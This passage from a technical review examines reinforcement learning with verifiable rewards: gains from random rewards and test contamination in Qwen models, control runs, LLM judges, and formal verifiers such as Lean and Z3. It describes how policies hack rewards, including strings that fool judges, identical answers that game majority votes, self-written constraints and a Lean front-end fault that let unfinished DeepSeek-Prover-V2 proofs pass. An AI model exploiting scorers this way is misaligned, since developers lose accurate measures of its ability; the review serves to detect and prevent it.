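The factor of 17 is weaker evidence than it looks, because under random rewards the main part of the update has no consistent direction and largely cancels out over many outputs, while even a small consistent bias adds up. The runs that improved without clipping are a stronger objection. Shao and colleagues also saw such runs, but attribute them to chance because results without clipping varied so much between seeds. Clipping probably biases training towards the model's existing habits, but a single run can drift towards a useful habit without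 it.

### Memorized test problems

Wu and colleagues argue that this habit is mostly memory. They gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest exactly for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. It also correctly answered 53.6% of these incomplete problems. In another example, the general model Qwen2.5-7B was given only "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". It completed the question about perfect powers of 2²⁴ word for word and correctly answered 7. When Qwen2.5-Math-7B was given the first 60% of each problem in LiveMathBench, a newer collection, it reproduced none of them.

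This is convincing evidence of contamination, meaning that test problems were in the model's training data. To find out whether contamination caused the gains, Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on newly generated arithmetic problems with five or ten steps. Correct rewards improved the model steadily, until its average reward exceeded the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. Random rewards gave small, unstable gains at most, and rewarding bad answers made performance collapse. But besides being new, these long decimal calculations are a different kind of task from competition mathematics. Habits that help on MATH-500 may be useless for them, so the experiment can't distinguish memorization from other explanations for the gains.

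Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for memorized answers inside the trained model. They measured perplexity, which is higher when the model assigns a text a lower probability. During training with incorrect rewards, the perplexity of MATH-500 answers fell, while the perplexity of the question and answer together rose. This did not happen in Llama or OLMo. The researchers traced the retrieval of answers to layers 18 to 20, and they could raise or lower accuracy on contaminated problems by strengthening or weakening certain neurons. Qwen3-8B showed the same signs of contamination, so the problem isn't limited to Qwen2.5.

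But the model also improved slightly on LiveMathBench, which the researchers treat as uncontaminated. It improved on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random. Yan and colleagues suggest the model had learned to present its solutions better.

### Ability that the model does not yet show

Chen and colleagues propose that strong models benefit because most of their outputs are right, so random rewards do less damage. Suppose that c outputs in a group of G are right. A perfect scorer would give them a total advantage, before division by the standard deviation, of

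c × (G − c) / G

and random rewards lose all of this on average. In a group of 16, the loss is 4 if eight outputs are right and 1.75 if fourteen are. The variance shrinks in the same proportion, which explains why strong models train more smoothly. It doesn't explain why they improve, because the loss is smaller only to the extent that there was less to gain. The formula also gives 1.75 when only two outputs are right.

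Chen and colleagues found that a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs improved under random rewards, unlike the ordinary Llama models that Shao and colleagues tested. Qwen2.5-Math-7B stopped improving when they replaced its training problems with harder ones from past AIME contests. They take these results as evidence against contamination as the explanation for the gains, although they acknowledge that the improved Llama's base model and teacher both show signs of having been trained on MATH-500. *Mirage or Method?* similarly reports that surprising results of this kind depend on how well the model can already do the task.

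Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) avoid the contamination problem in *Probe with Participation Trophies* by generating new arithmetic word problems. They took versions of OLMo-2-7B saved at different points before any reinforcement learning and trained each separately with correct and random rewards. The table compares three of these versions.

| Version of OLMo-2-7B | Mean gain, correct rewards (points) | Mean gain, random rewards (points) |
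|---|---|---|
| Early in pretraining | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| End of pretraining | 79.5 | 4.3 |
| Early in mid-training, which adds more task-focused data | not given here | 26.8 |

The mid-training version started at 13.5%. Four of its eight runs with random rewards ended between 59% and 77.5%, while the others gained much less or nothing. Jumps this large are hard to explain unless the model could already solve many of the problems and was failing for another reason, such as not finishing in the expected format. Mao and colleagues use the term "reachability" for what a model can attain through further training.

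They also trained two versions of the model on the same outputs with the same random rewards. When the outputs came from the mid-training version, that version gained 13.7 points on average, while the one from the end of pretraining gained 2.9. Both were trained on the same number of correct outputs that happened to earn a reward, so Chen and colleagues' account can't explain the difference. In another experiment, they replaced the questions with random tokens. A later mid-training version still rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5% when the prompt kept its instruction to solve a mathematics problem, but never exceeded 23% without it.

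The four explanations make different predictions about which models should gain from random rewards:

| Explanation | Models that should gain | Result that conflicts with it |
|---|---|---|
| Clipping | Those whose most likely habits are useful | Some runs improve without clipping |
| Contamination | Those that have memorized the test | OLMo-2 improves on newly generated problems |
| Strength | Those that already solve most of the problems | OLMo-2 improves from a start of 13.5% |
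| Reachability | Those with ability they don't yet show | None so far, but the gain itself serves as the measure of ability |

The clipping and contamination explanations are compatible, and Wu and colleagues combine them, because clipping amplifies likely tokens and memorized answers consist of likely tokens. Memorization probably inflates Qwen's gains on MATH-500, but random rewards can also bring out ability unrelated to memorization. The reachability explanation fits the widest range of results, partly because it predicts so little. Across twelve mid-training versions of OLMo-2, the average effect of random rewards ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded +10 points for only three versions. This variation may also explain why Shao and colleagues saw no benefit for the finished OLMo2-7B.

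The training prompts also affect the result. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards on 100 mathematics problems and reproduced the gain. When they used 10,000 varied chat prompts instead, the model barely improved on MATH and got worse on another set of contest problems. A version of OLMo 3 trained on 100 mathematics problems fell from 86% to about 32% on grade-school mathematics, while its general knowledge hardly changed.

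### Right answers from wrong reasoning

A reward can also be spurious when the final answer is right but the reasoning is wrong. Multiple-choice questions make this common, because a policy can guess or eliminate implausible options. Guo, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*, model the chance that an output with wrong reasoning still selects the right option as

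(1 − λ) × s + λ / n

where n is the number of options, λ is the weight of random guessing, and s is how strongly the model favours the right option despite its faulty reasoning. Multiplying this by the share of outputs with wrong reasoning gives the share of all outputs that earn a spurious reward.

Suppose that 40% of outputs reason wrongly, λ is 0.5, s is 0.6 and there are four options. An output that reasons wrongly then has a 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 / 4 = 0.425 chance of selecting the right option, so 17% of all outputs earn a spurious reward. If every output with sound reasoning selects the right option, 22% of rewards go to outputs with wrong reasoning. Raising the number of options to ten lowers the 17% to 14%. Keeping four options but making the wrong ones more tempting, so that s falls to 0.2, lowers the 17% to 9%.

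Guo and colleagues tested the effect of tempting options by training policies on questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, cut down to two options each. They then evaluated the policies on questions with ten options.

| Wrong option kept for training | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| The one the model chose least often | 49.4% | 39.9% |
| A random one | 52.4% | 46.7% |
| The one the model chose most often | 53.2% | 47.0% |

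Removing weak options therefore matters more than finding the strongest one. Training on all ten options gave 58.6% and 50.1%, but part of that advantage comes from the test questions also having ten options, since policies generally did best when the two numbers matched. These scores don't directly measure how often the reasoning was sound.

Some developers convert multiple-choice questions into open ones. This makes lucky guesses rarer but discards wrong options that experts wrote to expose particular misunderstandings. Developers who keep the options can have people grade the reasoning in a sample of rewarded outputs. If a task can be formalized, a verifier that checks every step would reject a faulty derivation even if its conclusion is true.

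### Control runs

Before training, a developer needs a fair starting score. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven widely read papers on reinforcement learning, including *Spurious Rewards*, and found that most reported starting scores well below those from official releases or standardized tests. In quite a few cases, the trained model scored lower than the untrained one did when properly tested. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* reports that even adding an irrelevant passage to the prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points without any training. A better test setup might also raise the trained model's score, so both models need testing under the same settings, with several prompts.

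The main control is an otherwise identical run with random rewards. For an LLM judge, a developer could shuffle the judge's scores among the outputs for each prompt. GRPO would then produce the same set of advantages but assign them to outputs at random. A second control rewards only the required format. Shao and colleagues recommend both baselines, as well as tests on models with different training data.

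| Control | Result that should cause doubt |
|---|---|
| Untrained model with the best of several simple prompts | It matches the trained model |
| Random or shuffled rewards, several seeds | They produce a similar gain |
| Reward for format alone | It produces a similar gain |
| A second and third model family | Only one family improves |
| Problems newer than the model, or newly generated | The gain shrinks or disappears |
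| Completing test problems from their first 60% | The model reproduces many of them |

In Shao and colleagues' experiment, training with correct rewards raised the model's MATH-500 score by 29.1 points, only 7.7 more than training with random rewards. That difference is a rough estimate of what the correct answers contributed, because the two runs may have improved in different ways. The share of answers containing code kept rising with random rewards, but with correct rewards it rose and then fell as the model got better at reasoning in words.

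Random rewards can also make a model worse, as they did with OLMo 3 in Clay and colleagues' experiment. Even a poor reward looks good against a control damaged in this way, so the comparison must still include the untrained model. One control run isn't enough either, given how widely Mao and colleagues' results varied between seeds.

Training a model with random rewards can also test for contamination. *Olmo 3* (2025) found that this produced no gain on any of its benchmarks, and took the result as a sign that test problems had been removed from the training data. A gain would have suggested contamination, but the lack of one is weaker evidence of clean data, because a contaminated model might also fail to improve. Asking the model to complete partial problems tests more directly whether it has memorized them.

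### What this means for LLM judges

These experiments with random rewards undermine one common argument for an LLM judge, that the policy improved on a mathematics benchmark after training with it, although none of them used a judge as the scorer. If the policy is a Qwen model and the benchmark is MATH-500, random rewards might have produced nearly the same improvement.

Comparing models trained with different scorers is more trustworthy than measuring gains over the untrained model, because both training runs have the same opportunity to bring out existing habits. For example, when Huang and colleagues added a small judge to a rule-based checker, the trained model scored 2.3 points higher than one trained with the checker alone. But a difference that small could be due to chance if each scorer has only one run.

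A judge's errors can matter even though random rewards can help, because an LLM judge may have many exploitable errors, whereas a coin toss has none. Random-reward gains and exploitation of the judge can also occur in the same run. Most of Shao and colleagues' spurious rewards produced large gains within the first 50 steps, so an early rise in accuracy could come from habits the model already had, before the policy starts to exploit the judge's flaw.

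## Replacing the judge with a formal verifier: the argument, the designs and the results

Audits and control runs can show that a judge has worked so far, but not that the policy will never find a flaw in it. The argument for a formal verifier is that there would be no flaw to find:

1. Training searches for whatever the scorer accepts, because GRPO reinforces every output that earns more than its group's average.
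2. Nobody knows everything that an LLM judge accepts.
3. A formal verifier accepts an output only if a proof shows that it meets the specification.
4. So, relative to the specification, more searching should not turn up false positives.

The experiments on empty answers support the first two premises. After Li and colleagues retrained their judge on strings that had fooled it, another search still found new strings that fooled it. A judge needs a low false positive rate on every pattern the policy might produce, including those nobody has thought of. If the third premise holds, a verifier's false positive rate is zero on every pattern, so no pattern has any exposure, however often the policy produces it.

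The third premise fails if the checker, or the program that runs it, has a loophole that lets a false proof pass. The next section examines whether this happens. The conclusion also holds only relative to the specification, which may be too easy to satisfy or may mistranslate the task. Two later sections cover these problems.

Several researchers make all or part of this argument. Gupta and Joshi cite a survey in which Srivastava and Aggarwal argue that RLVR almost eliminates reward hacking, because no policy can fool a proof checker or a compiler. Ulusan, Akbudak and colleagues (2026), in *FormalRewardBench*, call such rewards "cheap, scalable, and perfectly accurate". Bao, Fu and Witbrock (2025), in *Conflict-Aware Fusion*, replaced a learned reward model with a program that derives the consequences of given rules, and write that this eliminates the reward model's bias on such tasks. Chen,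 Fu and colleagues (2026), in *JURY-RL*, claim more cautiously that requiring a proof leaves a policy less room for hacking.

These statements assert the premise without testing it, and not everyone accepts them. Gupta and Joshi count formal proofs among the scorers that a policy can game. In *Sequent-Prover*, Ganguly, Chen and colleagues (2026) stress that a solver checks only what it receives, so it may return a valid result about the wrong problem.

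### Pass or fail on a whole proof

In the simplest design, the policy writes a complete Lean proof and receives a reward of 1 if Lean accepts it and 0 if not. Ulusan and colleagues credit this kind of reward with much of the recent progress of provers such as DeepSeek-Prover.

Kim and Yun (2026) used it as a baseline in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*. They used GRPO to train two 7B models that could already write Lean proofs, each on 10,000 samples from a collection of 3.26 million proofs. Lean had 15 seconds to check each attempt. They then measured the share of problems that each model solved at least once in 64 attempts.

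The gains were small. On MiniF2F, a set of olympiad-style problems, one model rose from 56.7% to 57.9% and the other from 57.2% to 57.4%. On ProofNet, which covers undergraduate mathematics, both fell by 0.1 points. Both models had already learned from the same collection of proofs, so they may have had little left to gain from another 10,000 samples.

### Credit for single proof steps

Lean also reports where a proof goes wrong. A Lean proof is a series of tactics, which are commands that each turn the current goal into simpler ones. The error log lists the tactics that failed. A tactic without an error is a sound step, even if it doesn't help to finish the proof.

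Kim and Yun turned this log into a second reward. Every tactic in an accepted proof receives 1. In a rejected proof, each tactic before the first error receives −0.05. The tactic with the first error and all later ones receive −0.1, because the later steps build on an invalid one. The training program subtracts the group's share of accepted proofs from this reward and adds the result to the ordinary advantage, but only at the first token of each tactic. That token usually names the tactic and so determines what the model will attempt in that step.

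Suppose that Lean accepts two proofs out of eight. The ordinary advantage is +1.73 for an accepted proof and −0.58 for a rejected one. At the first token of a tactic, the totals are:

accepted proof: 1.73 + (1 − 0.25) = 2.48

rejected proof, before the first error: −0.58 + (−0.05 − 0.25) = −0.88

rejected proof, from the first error on: −0.58 + (−0.1 − 0.25) = −0.93

The table shows results for the first of the two models, again with 64 attempts per problem.

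| Reward | MiniF2F | ProofNet |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 56.7% | 19.1% |
| Whole proof | 57.9% | 19.0% |
| Steps only | 56.8% | 17.9% |
| Whole proof and steps | 59.2% | 19.0% |

The gain of 2.5 points on MiniF2F amounts to about six of the 244 test problems. Distinguishing sound steps from faulty ones probably contributed little to it, since the two differ by only 0.05 in the example above. When Kim and Yun gave both the same penalty, the model scored 58.7% with 64 attempts, slightly worse than before, and 57.7% with 32 attempts, slightly better. The placement of credit mattered more, since spreading it over all the tokens of a tactic lowered the score from 59.2% to 57.8%.

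### Checking an argument in ordinary language

Many tasks call for an explanation that people can read rather than a Lean proof. *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* (Chen, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) studies such explanations on ProverQA, a set of puzzles that give a list of premises and ask whether a conclusion is true. Rewarding right answers raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the hard puzzles from 46.0% to 91.3%, but only 22.0% of the trained model's outputs combined a right answer with valid reasoning.

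The researchers first asked the policy to follow its explanation with a Lean proof. Large systems can write Lean well, and Delta-Prover, which the researchers cite, solves 95.9% of MiniF2F. The 7B model mostly could not write it well, and only 13.8% of its outputs on the hard puzzles earned the full reward. The proofs that Lean accepted were typically a single general-purpose command that had little to do with the explanation, so they did not show whether the policy's own reasoning was sound.

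Their solution, called PRoSFI, spares the policy from writing proofs. Alongside each step of its explanation, the policy fills in a short structured record with four fields: a label, the premises or earlier steps that the step relies on (at most four), the logical rule, and the conclusion in formal logic. An automatic prover then checks that each conclusion follows from the items listed. The reward has four levels:

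| Output | Reward |
|---|---|
| Right answer, every step verified | 1.0 |
| Right answer, some step not verified | 0.3 |
| Wrong answer in the correct format | 0.1 |
| Anything else | 0 |

The effect of the 0.3 reward changes during training. Before the policy can write any verified argument, right answers earn 0.3 and wrong ones 0.1, so GRPO reinforces right answers. Once it can, a group of eight might contain one fully verified output, five right answers with an unverified step and two wrong answers. The mean reward is then 0.34, and the advantages are +2.51, −0.14 and −0.90 respectively. A right answer with an unverified step now scores slightly below average, so training pushes the policy away from it.

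On the hard puzzles, PRoSFI reached 93.0% accuracy, and the share of outputs with both a right answer and valid reasoning rose from 22.0% to 76.1%. On a harder set that the researchers generated for testing, this share rose from 11.9% to 56.1%. The method also worked on puzzles in which each person either always lies or always tells the truth. On those with eight people, more than the policy had seen in training, the share rose from 47.9% to 80.9%.

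An LLM judge, GPT-OSS-120B, decided which reasoning was valid. Its verdicts didn't affect the reward, so training didn't directly reward the policy for fooling it, but it may have been more likely to approve arguments with explicit records. The prover can't be used to confirm the judge's verdicts, because it checks only the records, and the prose may contain claims that no record covers.

*Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) presents PROOF-R1, a method that scores each step separately. It also has the policy list each step's premises, rule and conclusion. A solver then looks for a situation in which everything else listed is true but the conclusion is false. If none exists, the conclusion follows, and later steps may use it.

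Suppose that all engineers and all managers have access to a building, and that Alex is an engineer but not a manager. A policy might treat only the rule about managers as relevant and conclude that Alex lacks access. The solver rejects this step because it finds a situation in which all managers have access, Alex is not a manager and Alex has access. It accepts the step from "Alex is an engineer" to "Alex has access" because no situation makes the premises true and that conclusion false.

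A step earns 0 if its record is malformed, 0.1 if the conclusion doesn't follow, 0.3 if it follows but the step misstates the rule or makes no real progress, and 1 if it passes every check. Because some rules are harder to apply than others, the training program subtracts from each score the recent average score for steps that use the same rule. It then works back from the final answer to find the steps that the answer relies on, and only those steps share in the advantage for a right or wrong answer. A digression therefore gains nothing from a right answer, whereas ordinary GRPO would reinforce it along with the rest of the response.

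Qwen3-8B was already about 96% accurate on ProverQA. PROOF-R1 raised the share of the model's steps that pass the strict rule check to 94.4%, compared with 89.3% for the best rival method. On the hard puzzles, removing the solver's signal lowered this share from 90.2% to 57.7% and accuracy from 92.6% to 90.3%. The training carried over to ProofWriter, another logic collection, where accuracy rose from 80.9% to 94.9%. The weaker Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gained less, and only 19.4% of its steps on the hard puzzles passed the strict check after training.

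The comparison with PRoSFI is doubtful. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, no rival method based on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved more than 40.0% of the hard puzzles, while the PRoSFI paper reports 93.0% with the same model. The tests weren't identical, because the PRoSFI paper left out puzzles whose answer is "uncertain", but a gap that large suggests that the PRoSFI baseline was trained far less effectively than the original. PROOF-R1's reward also includes the strict check, so training should raise its pass rate on that check. Removing the solver's signal is a better test because it changes only one component, and accuracy also fell.

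### Why rewarding the majority answer fails

Answer keys take human effort, so some researchers train without them by rewarding agreement. The policy answers a question several times, and every output with the most common answer earns 1. If v is the share of outputs that give this answer, the advantages are

with the majority: √((1 − v) / v)

against the majority: −√(v / (1 − v))

When half of the outputs agree, these are +1 and −1. When seven out of eight agree, they are +0.38 and −2.65, so training strongly suppresses the one output that differs, even if it is the only correct one. Chen, Fu and colleagues attribute the collapse of majority voting to this growing penalty.

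The penalty can't be the whole explanation, because a perfect scorer would produce the same advantages if seven out of eight outputs were right, and would do no harm. The deeper problem is that the policy's own outputs determine which answer is rewarded. Any answer that all the outputs share earns the maximum, so the policy can get full reward by putting the same symbol in every answer box, a trick that Chen, Fu and colleagues also describe. The majority-vote reward in *Spurious Rewards* had no such feedback loop, because Shao and colleagues took the votes from the untrained model and kept them fixed.

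### Requiring a proof of the majority answer

JURY-RL keeps the majority vote but rewards the winning answer only if it is proved. For each of 7,500 mathematics problems, the policy generates eight outputs. One language model makes up to eight attempts to translate the question and the majority answer into a Lean statement. A second model chooses a translation that appears faithful, and a third tries up to 16 times to prove it. If Lean accepts a proof, outputs with the majority answer get a reward of 1 and the others get 0.

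If no attempt succeeds, a fallback called ResZero applies. Let α be the majority's share of the outputs. For an output outside the majority, let z be the share of the other non-majority outputs that agree with it, and z̄ the average of z over all non-majority outputs. The rewards are

majority output: −cα + cα²

any other output: α(z − z̄) + cα²

where c is 0.01. Suppose that four of eight outputs give the majority answer, three give a second answer and one gives a third. The rewards are −0.0025, +0.086 and −0.248, which GRPO turns into advantages of −0.02, +0.84 and −2.42.

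The fallback therefore pushes the policy towards the runner-up, which has no proof either. In a run with Qwen2.5-7B, the fallback applied to 47% of groups at the start and 29% at the end. When the majority answer was wrong, the other outputs usually contained no right answer, so in much of this training the fallback must have pushed the policy towards other wrong answers. Chen, Fu and colleagues defend the fallback as a way to keep the policy's answers varied. But the argument for formal verifiers applies only to rewards based on a proof, and a large part of this training used rewards that were not.

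The table compares average scores on nine benchmarks of mathematics, code, instruction following and general knowledge.

| Reward | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 23.95 | 28.01 | 29.48 |
| Match with the true answer | 35.56 | 31.53 | 43.90 |
| JURY-RL | 35.40 | 31.85 | 43.90 |
| Match with a 72B model's answer | 35.13 | 32.00 | 41.82 |
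| 72B LLM judge | 33.98 | 30.88 | 41.61 |
| Majority vote | 32.64 | 30.92 | 41.42 |
| The policy's own confidence | 29.75 | 28.39 | 40.95 |

JURY-RL matched training on true answers without using any, but the differences between methods are hard to trust. Chen, Fu and colleagues also tested a version that seeks a proof but rewards the majority answer even if none is found. As they define it, this reward is the same as a plain majority vote, because the majority answer earns 1 with or without a proof. Yet this version scored 28.26, 30.55 and 34.16, which is 4.4, 0.4 and 7.3 points below the plain vote. Those gaps must come from chance or from some difference outside the reward rule. The 0.16-point gap between JURY-RL and training on true answers is therefore meaningless, and even JURY-RL's lead of one to three points over the LLM judge is uncertain.

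Much of the improvement also needed no information about correctness. Rewarding Qwen2.5-7B for its own confidence produced a gain of 11.5 points, compared with 14.4 from JURY-RL. This fits the experiments with random rewards, in which Qwen models improved by relying more on behaviors they already had.

The proof requirement made the scorer stricter. On the training problems, 84.5% of the answers the Lean pipeline accepted were right, compared with 75.9% for the LLM judge. The pipeline accepted 88.0% of right answers and the judge 96.1%. If half of the majority answers are right, the pipeline accepts about 16% of wrong answers and the judge about 31%, so J is 0.72 for the pipeline and 0.66 for the judge.

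That is a modest advantage for a method that is supposed to have no false positives. Chen, Fu and colleagues attribute the wrong acceptances mainly to faulty translations, not to Lean. These errors may still be harder to exploit than a judge's, because the policy controls only the answer, and other models write the Lean statement and the proof.

### Problems that the policy never solves

Ulusan and colleagues point out that a proof failing on its last line receives the same zero reward as a hopeless one. If every attempt in a group fails, the policy learns nothing from them, however close they came. Gupta and Joshi note that groups with identical rewards are common even when the verifier makes no mistakes.

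Assigning credit to individual steps helps a little when Lean rejects every proof in a group. Kim and Yun's method then gives −0.05 to steps before the first error and −0.1 to the rest. Both values are negative, so training still discourages a promising start, though less than the steps that follow it.

Ulusan and colleagues suggest using a learned model to score the quality of failed proofs, and they built *FormalRewardBench* to find out whether current models are good enough. It contains 250 pairs of a correct Lean proof and an incorrect attempt. They produced the incorrect ones in five ways, with 50 pairs each:

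- changing a single detail of a correct proof
- adding comments that defend a faulty proof
- writing Python code in place of Lean
- making mistakes typical of language models
- writing a long, sophisticated-looking proof that fails.

Models did poorly at telling correct proofs from incorrect ones. The best, Claude Opus 4.5, saw both proofs together in each order and chose the correct one both times for 59.8% of pairs. Random guessing would succeed on 25%. When it scored each proof separately, it gave the correct one a higher score in 70.1% of pairs. Models trained to write Lean proofs did worse than general ones, and the best of them reached 24.4% on the direct comparison. Newer models would probably do better.

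Also, none of the benchmark's 250 pairs tests whether a scorer can tell which of two incorrect proofs came closer to being correct. A scorer for failed proofs would need that ability, because Lean can already tell a correct proof from an incorrect one. A learned scorer would also bring back the problem that the verifier was meant to solve, since a policy could search for failed proofs that the scorer overrates. Keeping the scorer's rewards well below the reward for a verified proof, as PRoSFI does for unverified arguments, might limit the damage.

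Another reply is to sample more and keep the rare successes. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^K

A policy that solves a problem 2% of the time has a 15% chance of solving it at least once in eight attempts and a 73% chance in 64. Ganguly and colleagues build on this idea in *Sequent-Prover*, but use supervised fine-tuning and preference training instead of online reinforcement learning. A teacher model attempts each problem many times, and in each attempt it writes formal constraints and runs them through the solver Z3. The researchers keep the attempts that reach the right answer and contain a meaningful solver check. They train a smaller model to imitate these attempts, then to prefer them to failed or poorly supported ones.

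On 7,254 problems from 37 benchmarks, a 4B model's accuracy rose from 85.6% to 97.0%, and the share of problems it solved in all four attempts rose from 64.1% to 91.7%. On the same measure, a 27B model improved from 97.7% to 98.6%. The method needs known answers to select the successes, and more sampling doesn't help if the model has no chance of solving a problem (p = 0).

### Right answers without a proof

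A verifier that requires a proof rejects correct answers when no proof is found. The JURY-RL pipeline accepted about 30% of correct answers with one proof attempt per answer and nearly 90% with 16. Further attempts improved this only slightly. On MATH-500, going from 16 to 64 attempts raised the share accepted from 87.6% to 91.1% and doubled the running time.

These refusals seem to do limited harm. Chen, Fu and colleagues found that policies trained with different numbers of proof attempts reached similar final accuracy. Egashira and colleagues likewise found that a policy can often work around false negatives. Refusing slow proofs can even help. Kim and Yun tried time limits of 5, 10, 15 and 30 seconds for checking a proof. The 5-second limit gave the worst results because even fairly simple proofs exceeded it, but 15 seconds was better overall than 30. Kim and Yun suggest that a moderate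 limit teaches the policy to write shorter proofs, which are less likely to contain an error.

The refusals are more common on harder problems, however. The translation model in JURY-RL produced a usable Lean statement for 97.1% of the problems in MiniF2F, but for only 74.2% of Putnam competition problems and 66.7% of problems from the 2025 AIME contest. A policy therefore gets the least verified feedback on the problems from which it probably has the most to learn.

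Formal verifiers have a different difficulty with questions whose right answer is "this does not follow". Bao and colleagues translated 187 logic questions into Lean. Lean's result agreed with the expected answer on 99.0% of the 105 questions whose conclusion could be derived, but on only 71.7% of all 187, so it agreed on about 30 of the other 82. Failing to find a proof doesn't show that the conclusion doesn't follow. Solvers such as Z3 are better suited to these questions because they can return a counterexample. Ganguly and colleagues use a solver to test whether a claim and its negation are each consistent with the premises. If each is, the premises don't settle the question.

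### Computing time

Checking a finished proof takes little time. Bao and colleagues measured about 0.36 seconds per output on an ordinary processor. Kim and Yun found that scoring individual proof steps added almost no time, since Lean had to process each proof anyway. In PRoSFI, the policy finishes writing before the prover starts, which allows many checks to run in parallel. A training run of 960 steps took about 14 hours on eight GPUs.

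Finding a proof is much slower. A training step in the JURY-RL experiments took about 100 seconds with an answer key. The Lean pipeline added about 200 seconds and a 72B LLM judge about 80. These figures are for the start of training, before the pipeline has stored any results. The extra time shrinks as the policy repeats earlier answers. Checking only the majority answer also saves work, since a step with 128 problems needs 128 checks instead of up to 1,024. In a test on Qwen2.5-7B, trying to prove the second and third most common answers as well did not improve accuracy.

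The cost therefore depends mainly on which model writes the proof. If the policy writes it, the verifier is cheap to run, but the policy must be good at Lean. If another model writes it, a weaker policy can benefit, but the developer has to pay for a second large model.

### Tasks without a formal statement

All of these designs need a formal version of the task. Kim and Yun's theorems were already in Lean. PRoSFI and PROOF-R1 used puzzles whose premises come in both English and formal logic, so neither had to translate the question. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that such puzzles leave out much of ordinary language, including ambiguity and unstated background knowledge. Programs can have formal contracts, but these can be so weak that satisfying them is worth little. A later section covers this problem in Dafny.

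One response is to automate the translation, as JURY-RL does for mathematics. A language model chooses between the candidate translations, and 87.7% of those it approved in a test were faithful. The pipeline therefore still contains an LLM judge, which judges the translation rather than the policy's reasoning.

Ganguly and colleagues let the trained model write the formal version itself. Their benchmarks include medical examinations, commonsense questions and reading comprehension, which have no official formal statements. A model that writes its own constraints can leave out a premise or add a convenient one, and the solver will not detect either change. The researchers guarded against this by requiring a correct answer and filtering out trivial or poorly grounded constraints. If a developer used the solver's check as the only reward, a policy could learn to write constraints that make its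 answer pass.

For an essay or a conversation with a patient, even a faithful translation would cover only part of what makes the output good. A solver might confirm that a recommended dose is within a stated range, but not that the advice is clear or kind. A developer could use a verifier for the parts that can be stated formally and an LLM judge for the rest, but the policy could still exploit the judge's part of the reward.

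## Making sure the verifier accepts only real proofs

The argument for formal verifiers assumes that they accept an output only if a proof shows that it meets the specification. Lean's kernel is responsible for checking proofs, but several other programs are also involved in turning a policy's text into a reward. In two well-documented cases of reward hacking against Lean, the policy succeeded without exploiting a fault in the kernel.

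### From text to verdict

Lean processes a proof in stages:

1. The parser reads the text and works out its grammatical structure.
2. The elaborator fills in what the text leaves implicit. It also runs the tactics and produces a complete formal proof with every logical step written out.
3. The kernel checks each step of that proof. If it finds no error, Lean records the theorem.
4. A script written by the developer reads Lean's messages and turns them into a reward.

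Some proofs also use Lean's compiler, which translates functions into fast machine code, for long calculations that would be too slow in the kernel.

The kernel rejects any bad proof that a faulty tactic produces, so in principle only the kernel has to be correct. In practice, the reward also depends on the parser and the elaborator, which determine which statement reaches the kernel, and on the developer's script, which may give a reward without confirming that the kernel checked the proof.

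A policy can interfere with these stages because a Lean file is a program. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, a post by two formal verification practitioners, explains that while Lean is reading a file, the file can define new notation, replace the code that processes theorems, and write to disk. This flexibility is useful to mathematicians but dangerous when nobody has reviewed the file. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which are written to mislead, and it counts unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious.

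Lean also lets users write the keyword "sorry" in place of a missing proof, and it accepts the gap with a warning. Lean turns the keyword into an axiom, a statement assumed without proof, and every theorem that relies on the missing proof also depends on that axiom.

### The unfinished proofs of DeepSeek-Prover-V2

On 30 April 2025, news spread that DeepSeek's new prover had solved 49 problems from PutnamBench, a collection of university competition problems in Lean, far more than any earlier system. In the thread *DeepSeek-Prover V2* (Jiang, 2025), users of the Lean community's forum found a fault within about a day. One noticed that both example proofs in the paper's appendix used a search command, which looks for a lemma that would finish the proof, and that no other step contributed anything substantial. Another pointed out that one proof did not use most of the theorem's assumptions.

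Confirming the problem took several attempts. One user rechecked all of DeepSeek's published proofs for MiniF2F in Lean 4.9.0, the version DeepSeek had used, and found nothing wrong. A second user then pointed out that one of them was unfinished. The online version of Lean displayed a warning about a placeholder in it, but Lean 4.9.0 did not.

Rute (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List*, traced the problem to the placeholder that the search command leaves when it finds nothing. Combined with an unusual change of type in the proof, the placeholder triggered a fault in Lean's front end, which processes the proof text before the kernel checks the proof. Lean then printed no warning, didn't record the theorem and never passed the proof to the kernel. DeepSeek had apparently relied only on Lean's messages, so it took the absence of a warning as success. The fault affected at least three proofs,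 one for MiniF2F and two for PutnamBench. It was already fixed in newer versions of Lean, though it is unclear whether anyone had known about it.

Some routine checks would have caught the fault and others would not:

| Check | Would it have caught the fault? |
|---|---|
| Building the proofs as an ordinary Lean project | No |
| Listing the axioms that each theorem uses | Yes, because Lean would have reported that the theorem doesn't exist |
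| Replaying the stored proofs through the kernel | Not by itself, because Lean never stored the faulty theorem |

A reward script therefore needs to confirm that the named theorem exists, as well as check for errors. A forum member replied to Rute that any model trained by reinforcement learning will exploit such a fault if it finds one, and advised laboratories to build the safest possible checks into training from the start.

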